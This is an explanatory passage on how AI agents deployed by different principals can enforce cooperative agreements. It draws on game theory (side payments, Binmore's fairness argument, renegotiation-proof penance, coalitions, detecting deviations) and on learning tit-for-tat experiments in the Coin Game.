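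A payment removes the conflict between the highest total and the participation condition. Suppose only Player 1 helps, and Player 2 pays it t each round in something both value equally. Player 1 gets t − 1 and Player 2 gets 3 − t, so both gain if t is between 1 and 3, and the total is still 2. For instance, the downstream town could pay for its water in electricity.

Player 2 may be tempted not to pay, so the payment needs enforcing too. Suppose the players exchange help and a payment of t at the same time, and any refusal ends the arrangement. Player 1 then complies when δ is at least 1/t, and Player 2 when δ is at least t/3. A payment of 2 gives each player a payoff of 1 and requires a δ of about 0.67. A payment of about 1.73 requires the least patience, a δ of about 0.58.

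The sum does not determine the payment, since every t gives the same total. Clifton and Riché note in a footnote that, more generally, several policies may tie for the highest welfare. In their experiments they broke such ties with a term that favours more random policies. That is enough to coordinate two programs, but principals negotiating over t would probably want a better reason for choosing one value over another.

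Switching roles can work as well as payments. A coin toss before each round could decide which player can help at little loss. If that player always helps, each player averages half of −1 + 3, which is 1. A player who refuses saves 1 now and loses an average of 1 in every later round, so a δ of 0.5 is enough. Binmore describes a similar arrangement among vampire bats. A bat that fails to find blood for several nights dies, and a hungry bat begs from a roostmate, which may regurgitate some of its meal. Unrelated bats do this too, and they are much more likely to feed a bat that has fed them before. Binmore points out that animals that meet repeatedly and can keep track of each other can achieve whatever a legally binding insurance contract would achieve.

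### Binmore's argument for egalitarian terms

Binmore also argues that enforcement affects which welfare function people will consider fair. In his account, fairness evolved as a way to choose among the many equilibria of a repeated game. People judge terms roughly as Rawls proposed, by asking what they would accept behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their role. Harsanyi used the same thought experiment to defend utilitarianism.

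The argument is easiest to follow in Game 2. Suppose the payoffs are in a common unit and both parties start from 0.

1. Behind the veil, each party has an even chance of being Player 1 or Player 2. Both therefore agree on B, which has the highest sum.
2. The veil lifts, and one party learns that it is Player 2 and will get only 1. If an outside agency enforces the agreement, this party has to accept it, and the terms are utilitarian.
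3. If nobody enforces the agreement, the disappointed party would rather repeat the exercise, because a new chance at either role is worth 2.5 to it.
4. The parties can therefore rely only on terms that leave nobody wanting to repeat the exercise. In Game 2 these terms are S, where both roles pay 2.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (Binmore, 2006) requires the procedure for choosing an equilibrium to be as self-policing as the equilibrium itself. Robert Sugden, an economist who commented on the 2007 lecture, describes this requirement as a right to demand a re-run. It goes beyond the folk theorem, which does not rule out B, because Player 2 has no reason to accept the imaginary lottery that led to B.

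Binmore's general formulas allow for different standards of comparison. If x₁ and x₂ are the payoffs, s₁ and s₂ are the payoffs before the agreement, and w₁ and w₂ are weights that he calls social indices, the two solutions are:

- Utilitarian: maximize x₁/w₁ + x₂/w₂.
- Egalitarian: choose the best outcome at which (x₁ − s₁)/w₁ = (x₂ − s₂)/w₂.

Raising a party's index hurts that party under the utilitarian formula and helps it under the egalitarian one. When w₁ rises from 1 to 3 in Game 2 and w₂ stays at 1, the utilitarian solution moves from B to S, which lowers Player 1's payoff from 4 to 2. The egalitarian solution moves from S to a lottery that picks B with probability 0.8 and S otherwise, which raises Player 1's expected payoff from 2 to 3.6.

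Harsanyi would stop after the second step. He thought that a "moral commitment" binds people to what they would have agreed to behind the veil, so they need no outside enforcer. *Social Contract I* (Binmore, 1989) lists the source of this commitment as one of three difficulties with Harsanyi's model. Binmore later cited laboratory experiments in which nearly all subjects were defecting after playing the Prisoner's Dilemma for money about ten times. This is evidence against a strong general disposition to keep such agreements, but it doesn't rule out that some people have one or that upbringing could produce one. Binmore accepts Harsanyi's conclusion for a society whose government reliably enforces whatever people decide under fair conditions, but he doubts that real governments qualify, because officials have interests of their own. Principals who can sign binding contracts are closer to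 the case where Harsanyi's conclusion holds.

Rawls also reached egalitarian terms, but he did so by rejecting the assumption that people behind the veil maximize expected utility. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces Rawls's dispute with Harsanyi to continuity, one of the axioms of expected utility theory. Continuity requires that for any good, middling and bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad one is exactly as attractive as the middling one. Someone who refuses to risk a terrible life, however likely a better one is, violates this axiom. Binmore agrees with Harsanyi about continuity, so Binmore's egalitarian conclusion depends instead on the lack of enforcement.

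One objection is that the lucky party has no reason to agree to a re-run. In Game 2, Player 1 expects 4 from B and only 2.5 from another draw, so it will refuse, and Player 2 has no new way to force it to accept. Binmore can answer that people would stop using a fairness norm if the losers had no reason to respect its results. But this is a claim about how norms evolve, so it needs evidence about norms as well as the mathematics of repeated games.

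Sugden doubts that people use such a procedure. When two drivers meet at a crossroads, he says, the first to arrive usually goes first. Drivers follow this convention because they expect others to follow it, and they come to see breaches as unfair. They don't need to imagine an agreement behind a veil. Sugden suggests that the rule spread because it is easy to learn and to apply in new situations. Binmore agrees that most norms evolve gradually but maintains that fairness norms have a special structure. He concedes that his method is speculative.

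Binmore also points to experiments in which people divide a gain in proportion to each person's perceived worth, as the egalitarian formula implies. This support is limited, because the formula can fit many divisions if the indices can vary freely. He says that a lack of theory about how the indices depend on context has held back further experiments.

Binmore's theory of the indices makes the egalitarian solution less egalitarian than its name suggests. He expects social evolution to change the indices until, over a long enough period, self-policing parties reach an egalitarian solution that coincides with the Nash bargaining solution, which reflects bargaining power. In Game 2, with a status quo of (0, 0), the Nash solution is the even coin toss, which gives Player 1 an expected payoff of 3 and Player 2 an expected payoff of 1.5. Player 1's index would therefore settle at twice Player 2's,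 and people would come to regard the toss as an equal division.

### Many other agreements are enforceable too

The folk theorem shows that punishment can support a welfare optimum that meets its conditions, but it gives no reason to expect that optimum, because the same threats can support many other outcomes. In Game 1, suppose that Player 1 always cooperates and Player 2 defects in 40 percent of rounds, chosen by a public draw. Player 1 averages 1.2 and Player 2 averages 2.4. Player 1 still does better than under permanent mutual defection, so the threat of permanent mutual defection keeps Player 1 cooperating if δ is at least about 0.83. Very patient players could sustain almost any terms that give Player 1 slightly more than 1. They could also cooperate once in a hundred rounds and defect in the rest, or never cooperate at all.

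Uncertainty about the other player's type doesn't narrow the range of enforceable outcomes much. Fudenberg and Maskin study long games with a fixed end, where even a very small chance of an unusual type can support cooperation. But they can also approximate every outcome that the folk theorem allows in an endless game by changing what the unusual type does.

Principals who agree on a welfare function have at least named the equilibrium they want. They still have to believe that the others will play it. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and that each principal in Game 1 deploys either tit-for-tat or a constant defector. Their average payoffs per round are:

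| | Principal 2 deploys tit-for-tat | Principal 2 deploys a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal 1 deploys tit-for-tat** | 2, 2 | 0.9, 1.2 |
| **Principal 1 deploys a defector** | 1.2, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

This game is a Stag Hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Both matching choices are again equilibria, but both principals prefer the one in which they both deploy tit-for-tat. Binmore uses another Stag Hunt to explain why a promise may not be enough to reach the better equilibrium. In the principals' game, if Principal 1 plans to deploy tit-for-tat, it wants Principal 2 to do the same, because it then gets 2 instead of 0.9. If it secretly plans to deploy a defector, it still wants Principal 2 to deploy tit-for-tat, because it then gets 1.2 instead of 1. Principal 1 would promise to deploy tit-for-tat either way, so Principal 2 learns nothing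 from the promise.

Patience makes this problem easier. At a δ of 0.9, a principal does better by deploying tit-for-tat if there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. At a δ of 0.6, the chance has to be at least two-thirds, even though 0.6 is above the threshold of 0.5 for sustaining cooperation.

Larger groups may find it harder to settle on the same equilibrium. Wolitzky notes that when everyone can see everyone's actions, the patience that Friedman's simple threat requires need not rise with the number of players. But this assumes that the players all coordinate on the equilibrium they want. Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis have called the lack of anyone to arrange this the "missing choreographer" problem. Wolitzky knew of no work on whether this problem gets worse in larger groups when the game is repeated.

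## Whether punishment is credible and who may carry it out

A threat deters a player only if the player expects someone to carry it out. In Game 1, mutual defection lowers the total payoff from 4 to 2, so an agent that wants only the highest total will punish a deviation only to prevent further ones. Suppose the other agent keeps defecting, but one round of retaliation would make it cooperate from then on. Retaliating gives a total of 2 now and 4 in every later round, while tolerating the defections gives 3 in every round, so the agent will retaliate if it is patient enough. But a selfish principal can avoid this retaliation by deploying an agent that always defects, since punishing that agent would not change its behavior.

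### Altruism weakens punishment

Caring about others can undermine punishment even when everyone cares equally. Povey (2011), in *The socially optimal level of altruism*, explains this with a parable about islanders drinking beer in adjoining gardens. One at a time, each finishes a bottle and either walks to the bin or throws the bottle into a neighbour's garden. The islanders can deter littering by threatening to throw their own bottles into the offender's garden.

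In the model behind the parable, an endless sequence of players each move once. A player who throws the bottle saves the effort of the walk, but the neighbour loses 1. The effort varies at random and is worth at most 1, so the total payoff is highest if nobody ever throws. Each player values a unit of someone else's payoff at θ times a unit of their own, so θ is 0 for a selfish player and 1 for a fully altruistic one. Without punishment, a player throws whenever the effort exceeds θ, so throwing stops completely only if players are fully altruistic.

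Once the islanders can punish, altruism affects them in three ways. It helps by making them less tempted to litter. But it also makes them less willing to throw a bottle at an offender, and it makes the punishment milder, because an altruistic offender minds a bottle in their own garden only a little more than one in somebody else's. Povey finds that when θ is just below 1, the clean outcome always breaks down, however patient the islanders are. They are still tempted to litter when the bin is far away, but hardly anyone will punish and no offender much minds being punished.

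Suppose the cost of the walk is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the punishment stays equally harsh over time. Under Povey's formulas, with a discount factor δ of 0.5, the island can stay clean only if the level of altruism θ is between 0 and 0.6. With a δ of 0.9, the upper limit rises to about 0.96 and there is no lower limit, so even spiteful players would walk to the bin. An altruism level of about 0.42 works for the widest range of δ.

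The result depends on the gain from defecting being nearly as large as the harm it causes. In Game 1, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 and costs the other player 2, so any θ above 0.5 removes the temptation. Less altruism also helps if both players have it. With a θ of 0.25, the threat of permanent mutual defection sustains cooperation from a δ of about 0.29 instead of 0.5. But Povey assumes that everyone has the same θ, and a principal can't count on that. If an altruistic agent meets a selfish one, the selfish agent is just as tempted to defect as before, and the altruistic agent is still reluctant to punish it.

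### The temptation to start again

Povey also assumes that the islanders can resist letting an offender off. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that players who can talk to each other would do so. Game theorists usually test a threat by asking whether any single player would gain by backing out when the time comes. A plan that passes this test after every possible history is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Permanent mutual defection passes in Game 1, because a player who expects the other to defect does best to defect too.

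Both players would still do better by abandoning the punishment together, since they get 1 each from mutual defection and could get 2 each by cooperating again. One of them might propose to overlook the deviation, and the other would gain by agreeing. If both expect this, a deviator gets 3 once and 2 in every later round, so the threat no longer deters anyone. Farrell and Maskin find it inconsistent to assume that players can reach cooperation at the start but would give it up forever because one of them cheated once.

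They therefore propose a stricter test. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if it never prescribes, after any history, a course of play that is worse for both players than one it prescribes after a different history. Permanent mutual defection fails this test as a punishment for leaving mutual cooperation, since both players would do better by returning to cooperation, but it passes if the plan is to defect from the first round whatever happens, because that plan contains nothing better to switch to. So the test eliminates some threats but doesn't lead players to a good agreement.

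### Penance

The players can solve the problem in Game 1 by making the punishment profitable for the punisher. A player who defects must cooperate in the next round while the other player defects, and then both return to cooperation. The table gives Player 1's payoff and then Player 2's after Player 1 defects alone:

| | Round of the deviation | Next round | Every later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 forgives | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
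| Both defect forever | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1 does penance | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

As with tit-for-tat, Player 1 gains 1 by deviating and loses 2 a round later, so the penance deters deviation if δ is at least 0.5. Player 1 could refuse the penance by defecting again, which would give it 1 instead of 0. It would then owe the same penance in the next round and lose 2 there, so a δ of at least 0.5 also deters refusal. Player 2 gets 3 from the penance and only 2 from forgiving, so it has no reason to accept an offer to start again. At a δ of 0.9, the average payoffs from the penance round onwards are 1.8 for Player 1 and 2.1 for Player 2.

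The total payoff falls only to 3 during the penance, compared with 2 under mutual defection, yet one round of penance deters deviation at the same δ as permanent mutual defection. It doesn't fully compensate Player 2, who lost 2 in the deviation and receives only 1 more than usual a round later.

Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that sufficiently patient players of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can use punishments that benefit the punisher to sustain every outcome the folk theorem allows. The possibility of renegotiation therefore rules out none of those outcomes.

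Farrell and Maskin give a general recipe for games with two players. For each possible offender, the players look for a pair of actions with two properties:

- The offender gets less than its agreed payoff, even if it responds as well as it can.
- The other player gets at least its agreed payoff.

An offender takes these actions for a fixed number of rounds and starts over if it cheats. If the punisher cheats, the offender is released and the punisher's own punishment begins. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) identifies a mistake in the proof and repairs it under slightly stronger conditions.

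In a reply to van Damme, Farrell and Maskin report that renegotiation narrows the range of sustainable outcomes in most games, though not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One example is a market in which two firms repeatedly choose how much to produce. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove that in almost every two-player game, patient players have at least one Pareto-optimal equilibrium that is weakly renegotiation-proof. However, that equilibrium may not be the one that the principals' welfare function selects.

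Economists also disagree about what players would be willing to renegotiate. *Reneging and Renegotiation* models a player who finds it harder to make a fresh start after cheating, because the others distrust its promises. This allows more cooperation in some games but rules out Pareto-optimal equilibria in others. Players could also discourage offers of forgiveness by agreeing that whenever a player refuses such an offer, they will switch to terms that favour that player.

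### An agent that would waive the penance

The punisher in Game 1 collects the penance out of self-interest. A total-maximizer in its place would waive the penance by cooperating, because that gives a total of 4 instead of 3. Agents that maximize the product of the payoffs or the lower of the two retaliate when they expect a defection, but they would cooperate here too, because collecting leaves the offender with 0. An agent that gives the other player's payoff a weight of θ values collecting at 3 and waiving at 2 + 2θ, so it collects only if θ is below 0.5.

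Principals who build a welfare function into their agents can look for penalties that don't lower its value. For example, if the players of Game 1 can make payments, the offender could pay the other player 2 while both cooperate, which makes the payoffs 0 and 4 and leaves the total unchanged. An agent that maximizes the total has no reason to waive this fine or to insist on it.

Some penalties even raise the total payoff. In the earlier game, Player 1 can give up 1 to raise Player 2's payoff by 3. If Player 1 is the offender, its penalty is to help without getting help in return. The total in that round is 2, compared with an average of 2/3 under the terms that the Nash product selects, so a total-maximizer would impose the penalty. But if Player 2 is the offender, it must give up 2 to raise Player 1's payoff by 1. The total in that round is −1, so a total-maximizer would refuse to impose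 the penalty.

A principal could also use the welfare function only to select a plan, and instruct its agent to follow the agreed plan even when one step lowers total welfare.

### A licence to punish

Penance shows why principals would want to agree beforehand on a licence to punish. Suppose two tit-for-tat agents in Game 1 have been cooperating and one defects by accident. The other copies the defection in the next round, the first copies that, and they take turns defecting alone, for an average of 1.5 each. Each treats the other's penalty as a new offence because the penalty and the offence are the same action. Under the penance plan, the agents keep track of who owes a round, and defecting against a player who owes one doesn't count as an offence.

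A licence can also limit the severity of punishment, which helps the punisher as well as the offender. If the penance in Game 1 lasts n rounds, the offender gets 0 in each of them and 2 afterwards, for a discounted average of 2δⁿ. It can get 1 by refusing the penance and defecting forever, so it will submit only if 2δⁿ is at least 1. At a δ of 0.9, it will accept up to six rounds, but at a δ of 0.6 it will accept only one. One round is enough to deter in both cases, and a punisher who demands more out of anger may get no penance at all.

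An offender also has to believe that cooperation will resume. If the downstream town cuts the upstream town's electricity without explanation, the upstream town may see this as the start of a feud and take even more water. It has less reason to do so if both towns have signed an agreement that sets the penalty at three days without power for each day of excess water. The upstream town then knows when the penalty will end and what would prolong it. But the agreement doesn't give the town a reason to care about the future. At a δ of 0.4, a player in Game 1 would refuse even one round of penance, whatever it had signed.

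The strategic value of a licence, discussed above, depends on what the parties expect of each other. People may also defend a licence on moral grounds, arguing that a party who agreed to a penalty has no right to complain when it comes. If a weak party accepted harsh terms under threat, the licence may still work strategically because the party expects the penalties and submits to them, but its consent does little to justify them. Consent also covers only the parties who gave it. The upstream town's council can agree to power cuts on behalf of the town, but a hospital patient who needs electricity might still object.

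The difference is clearest when the punished party denies having deviated. Suppose Player 1 accuses Player 2 and defects to collect a penance. Player 2 denies deviating, treats Player 1's defection as the real offence, and demands a penance of its own. If neither submits, both defect and get 1 in every round. A player convinced that the other won't submit does better by submitting if δ is above 0.5, because getting 0 once and 2 in every later round is then worth more than getting 1 in every round. This is true whether the player is guilty or innocent.

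The licence to punish can work against an innocent party. Making punishment profitable overcomes players' reluctance to punish, but it may also encourage false accusations, since the accuser gets 3 from a penance and would otherwise have got 2. Mutual defection creates no such incentive because it hurts both players.

The moral claim fails in this case. Player 2 agreed to a penalty for deviating, so if it didn't deviate, its agreement doesn't cover the penalty. Player 1 may have had good evidence for the accusation, which makes its mistake more excusable, but Player 2 never consented to be punished on Player 1's suspicion.

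The parties could extend their consent to a procedure, such as letting an inspector make findings that bind both towns. A town that accepted the procedure can't fairly object to the inspector making the final decision, but it can still say that the finding was wrong and ask for compensation if later evidence clears it. The procedure is also strategically useful, even if the inspector knows no more than the towns, because both towns then know which of them owes the penance.

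### Who punishes a failure to punish?

When there are only two players, the wronged player may punish the offender only because the offender would otherwise punish them for being lenient. The usual proof of the folk theorem for subgame-perfect equilibria relies on this threat, according to a review of van Damme's published paper, *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989). In a larger group, other members can punish leniency instead, but each may prefer to leave it to someone else.

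*Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) points out that if a group prefers not to shrink, expelling an offender hurts its loyal members as well as the offender, which makes the threat of expulsion less credible. The paper shows that ostracism can still support cooperation, even in a game with a known last round.

Many societies assign enforcement to specialists such as police officers and judges. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2018), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, ask when this works better than leaving enforcement to the community. In the simplest version of their model, a group of producers repeatedly choose how much effort to spend on benefiting the others. One member may serve as an enforcer, who shares in the benefits without producing anything and can spend effort on hurting a producer. Everyone sees what everyone else does. Nobody is altruistic, so the enforcer needs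 a reason to punish, just as the producers need a reason to work. Acemoglu and Wolitzky look for the strategies that support the most cooperation at a given δ.

If a specialist enforcer can inflict enough harm for the effort spent, the best arrangement is lenient towards producers. The enforcer punishes a deviant producer once, as harshly as possible, and everyone immediately goes back to cooperating. If the enforcer fails to punish, all the producers stop cooperating, which gives the enforcer a reason to punish.

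If the community also punishes a deviant producer by withdrawing its cooperation, it weakens the enforcer's punishment, because the enforcer punishes only to preserve the benefits of future cooperation. Suppose those benefits are worth 2 to the enforcer in each round and the discount factor δ is 0.9. If cooperation resumes in the next round, it is worth 18 to the enforcer, who will spend up to that much on a punishment. If the producers first stop cooperating for five rounds, future cooperation is worth only about 10.6, and the enforcer will spend no more than that.

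When enforcers are less effective, the best arrangement is for the enforcer to punish the deviant producer, who then works harder than the others for one round. If the group can exclude a single producer from the benefits of cooperation, temporary exclusion works better than extra work.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also argue that specialist enforcers make accidents less dangerous. When a community relies on the threat of a general collapse, a single mistake by a producer can set it off. With an enforcer, cooperation collapses only if a producer makes a mistake and the enforcer then makes another. But Farrell and Maskin's objection applies to the threat against the enforcer, because the producers also lose if cooperation collapses and would like to forgive. Acemoglu and Wolitzky require their equilibria to be subgame-perfect, which doesn't rule out such threats. In an extension of the model, enforcers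 can punish each other directly, and the producers then withhold cooperation only temporarily.

### Groups that deviate together

So far, each deviation has involved only one player. With three or more principals, some of them may break the agreement together and share the gains. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2019) studies coalitions whose members can coordinate their actions for one round but can't commit to what they'll do in later rounds. An agreement is stable if, after every history, no coalition can make all its members better off by deviating for one round, given how everyone will play afterwards.

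Their example is about three people, Ann, Bella and Carol, who decide every month which two of them will share a room.

| | Ann | Bella | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bella share | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bella and Carol share | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ann and Carol share | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In a single month, no arrangement is stable. If Ann and Bella share, Bella and Carol would both do better by sharing with each other, and the other pairings have the same problem. But if the three choose every month, Ann and Bella can deter this deviation. They share as long as nobody interferes, and if Bella leaves to share with Carol, Ann and Carol share from the next month on. Bella then gets 3 once and 1 in every later month instead of 2 every month, so she stays if δ is at least 0.5. Carol would gain from the deviation, but she can't carry it out without Bella.

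The same idea works much more generally. *Conventions and Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2020) shows that when actions are publicly observed and no two players have identical preferences, patient players can still enforce everything the folk theorem allows. To stop a coalition, the others only need to punish one member as if that member had acted alone.

Punishments that treat everyone alike are less reliable. Permanent mutual defection fails Ali and Liu's test in Game 1 because both players would gain by cooperating with each other in any single round. Penance passes the test because any change that helps the offender makes the punisher worse off.

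The coalition has a better chance if its members can pay each other. Bella gains at first but loses 1 in every month after the deviation, which leaves her 8 worse off overall at a δ of 0.9. Carol gains 1 in the first month and 2 in every later month, worth 19 at the start. She could pay Bella 10 to join her, and both would gain. If everyone can see the payment, the others can take it into account when choosing whom to punish, and Ali and Liu show that the range of enforceable outcomes is again as wide as when only individuals deviate. If the payment is secret, the others can't adjust their response, and the coalition can divide its total gain so that every member benefits.

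Secret payments make some punishments useless, however patient the players are. A stable agreement must then give every coalition at least the total it could secure even if everyone else tried to minimize it. Ali and Liu give an example with three players who divide a dollar every round. Player 1 and either of the others can impose any division, but nobody can change the division without Player 1. With public payments and δ of at least 0.5, Players 2 and 3 can keep half each, because Player 1 takes everything from then on if either of them helps to change the division. With secret payments, Player 1 always ends up with the whole dollar. If payments became secret, principals who had chosen an egalitarian welfare function could similarly lose its benefits, even if nobody's patience or preferences had changed.

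If all the players can jointly choose any outcome and pay each other secretly, a stable agreement must maximize their total payoff after every history, including after a deviation. If a punishment lowered the total, the players could call it off and share the gain. Selfish players who can bargain this freely therefore cannot carry out a wasteful punishment, just as a single agent that wants only the highest total cannot.

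In Game 1, this would require expecting both players to cooperate whatever happened in earlier rounds. Either player could then get at least 3 by defecting in every round, but the total is only 4, so no agreement is stable. This conclusion relies on Ali and Liu's assumption that later play can't depend on secret payments. The assumption is hard to believe for two players, since both know what they paid each other. It is more plausible in a large group, where two members can hide a payment from the rest. Ali and Liu apply the idea to labour markets, where workers or firms may be able to enforce terms that favour their side if everyone can see past wages. If only the employer and the employee know a wage, such schemes fail, and the only stable outcomes are those that no group of firms and workers could improve on in a single round.

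## Telling a deviation from compliance

Before anyone can punish a deviation, they have to notice it. A breach is easy to see if the treaty lists gate settings. But if the two towns agreed to maximize the combined value of the harvest and the catch, an inspector has to work out which settings would have achieved this, given what the upstream manager knew in June.

The inspector often can't tell whether the manager has deviated. Several gate settings may be equally good, so a manager who chooses one the inspector didn't expect may still be complying. A poor catch may be due to disease in the fish rather than the gate settings. The inspector also can't observe what the manager was trying to achieve, so an honest misjudgement that favours the upstream town looks the same as deliberate favouritism.

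Researchers who build learning agents have tried several ways to tell a deviation from compliance. An agent can compare the other agent's actions with the agreed policy, compare its own rewards with those it should have received under the agreement, or estimate the probability that the other agent is cooperating.

### Comparing actions with the agreed policy

The simplest rule treats any action that the agreed policy doesn't prescribe as a deviation. This works in Game 1, where only one action counts as cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) tried the rule in the Coin Game in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. In this game, two players move around a grid and pick up coins in two colours, one for each player. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The total score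 is highest when each player takes only coins of its own colour.

Researchers trained cooperative policies for a coin-collecting game by rewarding each agent for the players' combined points, and selfish policies by rewarding each agent for only its own. They then built an agent that cooperates until its partner's move differs from the cooperative policy, and plays selfishly from then on. Two of these agents averaged 2 points each, the same as two selfish agents, while two unconditional cooperators averaged 68. A player can often reach a coin by several equally good routes, and the strict rule treats an unexpected route as a defection.

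Lerer and Peysakhovich's own agent instead measures how much the partner gained by departing from the policy. It simulates the rest of the game with the action the partner took and with the action the policy prescribed, and records the difference in the partner's reward as a debit. Once the debits pass a threshold, it plays selfishly for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained. If the partner takes a different but equally good route, the debit is about zero. Two such agents averaged 63, and a partner did better by cooperating with one than by playing selfishly against it.

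This agent has to see its partner's actions, know its partner's payoffs and simulate the game accurately. It also needs a threshold for punishment. A high threshold allows for simulation errors but also lets the partner cheat a little without being punished.

### Comparing rewards with what was promised

An agent that can't see the other's actions can still watch its own rewards, as the downstream town could watch its catch. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) tested this in a game in which two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake. A young fish is worth 1, but one that swims across to the other side matures and is worth 3. The agents do best together if each leaves the young fish for the other, but neither can see what the other catches.

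Their agent cooperates as long as its average reward is above a threshold,

T = (1 − α)R_C + αR_D,

where R_C is its average reward when both cooperate, R_D is its average reward when it cooperates and its partner defects, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how lenient it is. In the fishing game, the agent cooperated with cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from fully exploiting it.

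The leniency lets a partner gain by defecting some of the time. In Game 1, R_C is 2 and R_D is 0, so an α of 0.25 gives a threshold of 1.5. A partner can then defect in just under a quarter of the rounds without being punished, and it averages almost 2.25 instead of 2.

Rewards are also a poor guide when the harm from cheating is rare but large. Peysakhovich and Lerer modified the video game Pong so that a player who scores gets 1 point and the other loses 2, so the players do best together if neither scores. In a riskier version, the other player has a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing. The average loss is the same, but a victim may not notice anything for a long time. In games of 1,000 steps, trying to score instead of cooperating earned a player 5.7 points more when partnered with the reward-watching agent, but 2.5 points less when partnered with the agent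 that judges actions by their expected effects.

Bad luck can also make an honest partner look guilty. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe an experiment in which one person divides money by choosing between two dice, only one of which usually gives an even split. An agent that judges by rewards would blame a person who chose the fair die but rolled badly. People often do the same, since the subjects relied heavily on how the die landed.

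### Estimating the probability of cooperation

A third approach uses the other party's past behavior as evidence. The 2018 paper *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* trains a neural network to estimate how cooperative an opponent is. During play, the agent responds with a policy slightly more cooperative than the one it detects, so that two wary agents can gradually reach full cooperation.

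Estimates like this depend on what the agent believed beforehand. Suppose honest agents in Game 1 defect by mistake in 5 percent of rounds, while cheats defect in 20 percent. Two defections in ten rounds are then about four times as likely to come from a cheat as from an honest agent. If one agent in ten is a cheat, the probability that this agent is cheating rises to only 31 percent, but if half of all agents are cheats, it rises to 80 percent. Two principals with different prior beliefs could therefore reason correctly from the same record and disagree about whether to punish.

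### Learning tit-for-tat

In all these methods, researchers train the agents' policies before the agents meet. Clifton and Riché instead wanted agents that could enforce an agreement while still learning about their environment. They aimed for a learning equilibrium, in which no principal can gain by deploying a different learning algorithm.

Clifton and Riché's construction divides time into blocks. In a cooperative block, the agents first learn which policies maximize the welfare function and then use what they have learned. If one agent deviates at any point in the block, the other spends the next block punishing it. The punishing agent learns a policy that holds the deviator's payoff as low as possible, uses it until the block ends, and then returns to cooperation. Clifton and Riché chose limited punishment over permanent punishment because they wanted the agents to be forgiving.

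Their theorem assumes perfect policy monitoring, which means that each agent can check whether every action of the other is the one that the agreed algorithm would have taken. It states that two agents built this way form a learning equilibrium and approach a policy pair that maximizes the welfare function, at least compared with similar policies. Apart from the participation condition, the main assumptions are:

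- Both agents see the state of the environment and each other's actions and rewards.
- Rewards are bounded.
- The agents' estimates of the cooperative and punishment policies improve fast enough.
- The time spent learning becomes a negligible share of the total.
- The environment is ergodic, so that the long-run results of any pair of policies don't depend on where the agents start.

Ergodicity is the most restrictive of these assumptions because it excludes cases where harm is irreversible. If the upstream town takes so much water that the last fish die, no later cooperation will bring back the catch, and the downstream town may have nothing left to threaten. Clifton and Riché call the assumption unrealistic and perhaps the most important obstacle to applying their framework to real-world agents.

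The punishment may also be too short. In Game 1, an agent that always defects gets 3 per round for a whole cooperative block, because the other agent doesn't respond until the block ends. It then gets 1 per round while it is punished. If the blocks are about equally long, it averages 2, the same as an honest agent. If defecting alone gave 3.5 instead of 3, it would average 2.25, more than an honest agent. Punishing for two blocks would solve the problem in this example by lowering the defector's average to about 1.83. The proof, which is in a working draft, appears to leave out what a deviator gains before the punishment starts.

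### Testing an agent that is still learning

Real agents can rarely check each other's algorithms. For this case, Clifton and Riché built a family of agents that they call learning tit-for-tat. Each agent trains one network to maximize the sum of the rewards and another to minimize the other agent's reward. It also keeps two models of the other agent:

- The cooperative model predicts how the other would act if it were learning to maximize the sum.
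- The unconstrained model is fitted to whatever the other has actually been doing.

If the other agent is honest, the cooperative model should predict its actions about as well as the unconstrained one. To allow for chance, the agent uses a bootstrap test, which estimates how much a result might vary by drawing repeatedly from the same data:

1. It draws 20 observations at random, with replacement, from the last 200.
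2. It calculates how likely the other's actions in this sample are under each model, and subtracts the logarithm for the unconstrained model from the logarithm for the cooperative one.
3. It repeats this 50 times and finds the 95th percentile of the differences.
4. If that percentile is below zero, it concludes that the other isn't cooperating. For stability, Clifton and Riché average the percentile over the last 20 steps.

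An agent punishes only if the unconstrained model fits better in nearly all of the samples. Suppose the cooperative model gives a 5 percent chance of defection in each round of Game 1, and the other agent actually defects in 25 percent of rounds. The unconstrained model clearly fits the average sample better. But the cooperative model fits better in the roughly 9 percent of samples that contain two defections or fewer, so the other agent will usually pass the test. An agent that defects in 40 percent of rounds will usually fail it.

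### The 2020 experiments

Clifton and Riché ran each experiment ten times with small neural networks. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two learning tit-for-tat agents came to cooperate. When a learning tit-for-tat agent played against a naive learner, which pursues only its own reward, it detected the defections and both agents ended up defecting.

In the Coin Game, two learning tit-for-tat agents learned to pick up only their own coins, while two naive learners never reached mutual cooperation. When a naive learner played a learning tit-for-tat agent, it earned less than it did against another naive learner, but the tit-for-tat agent's payoffs were also very low. The tit-for-tat agent's punishment network learns only to reduce the other agent's reward, regardless of the effect on the tit-for-tat agent's own reward, so a principal might soon want to stop the punishment.

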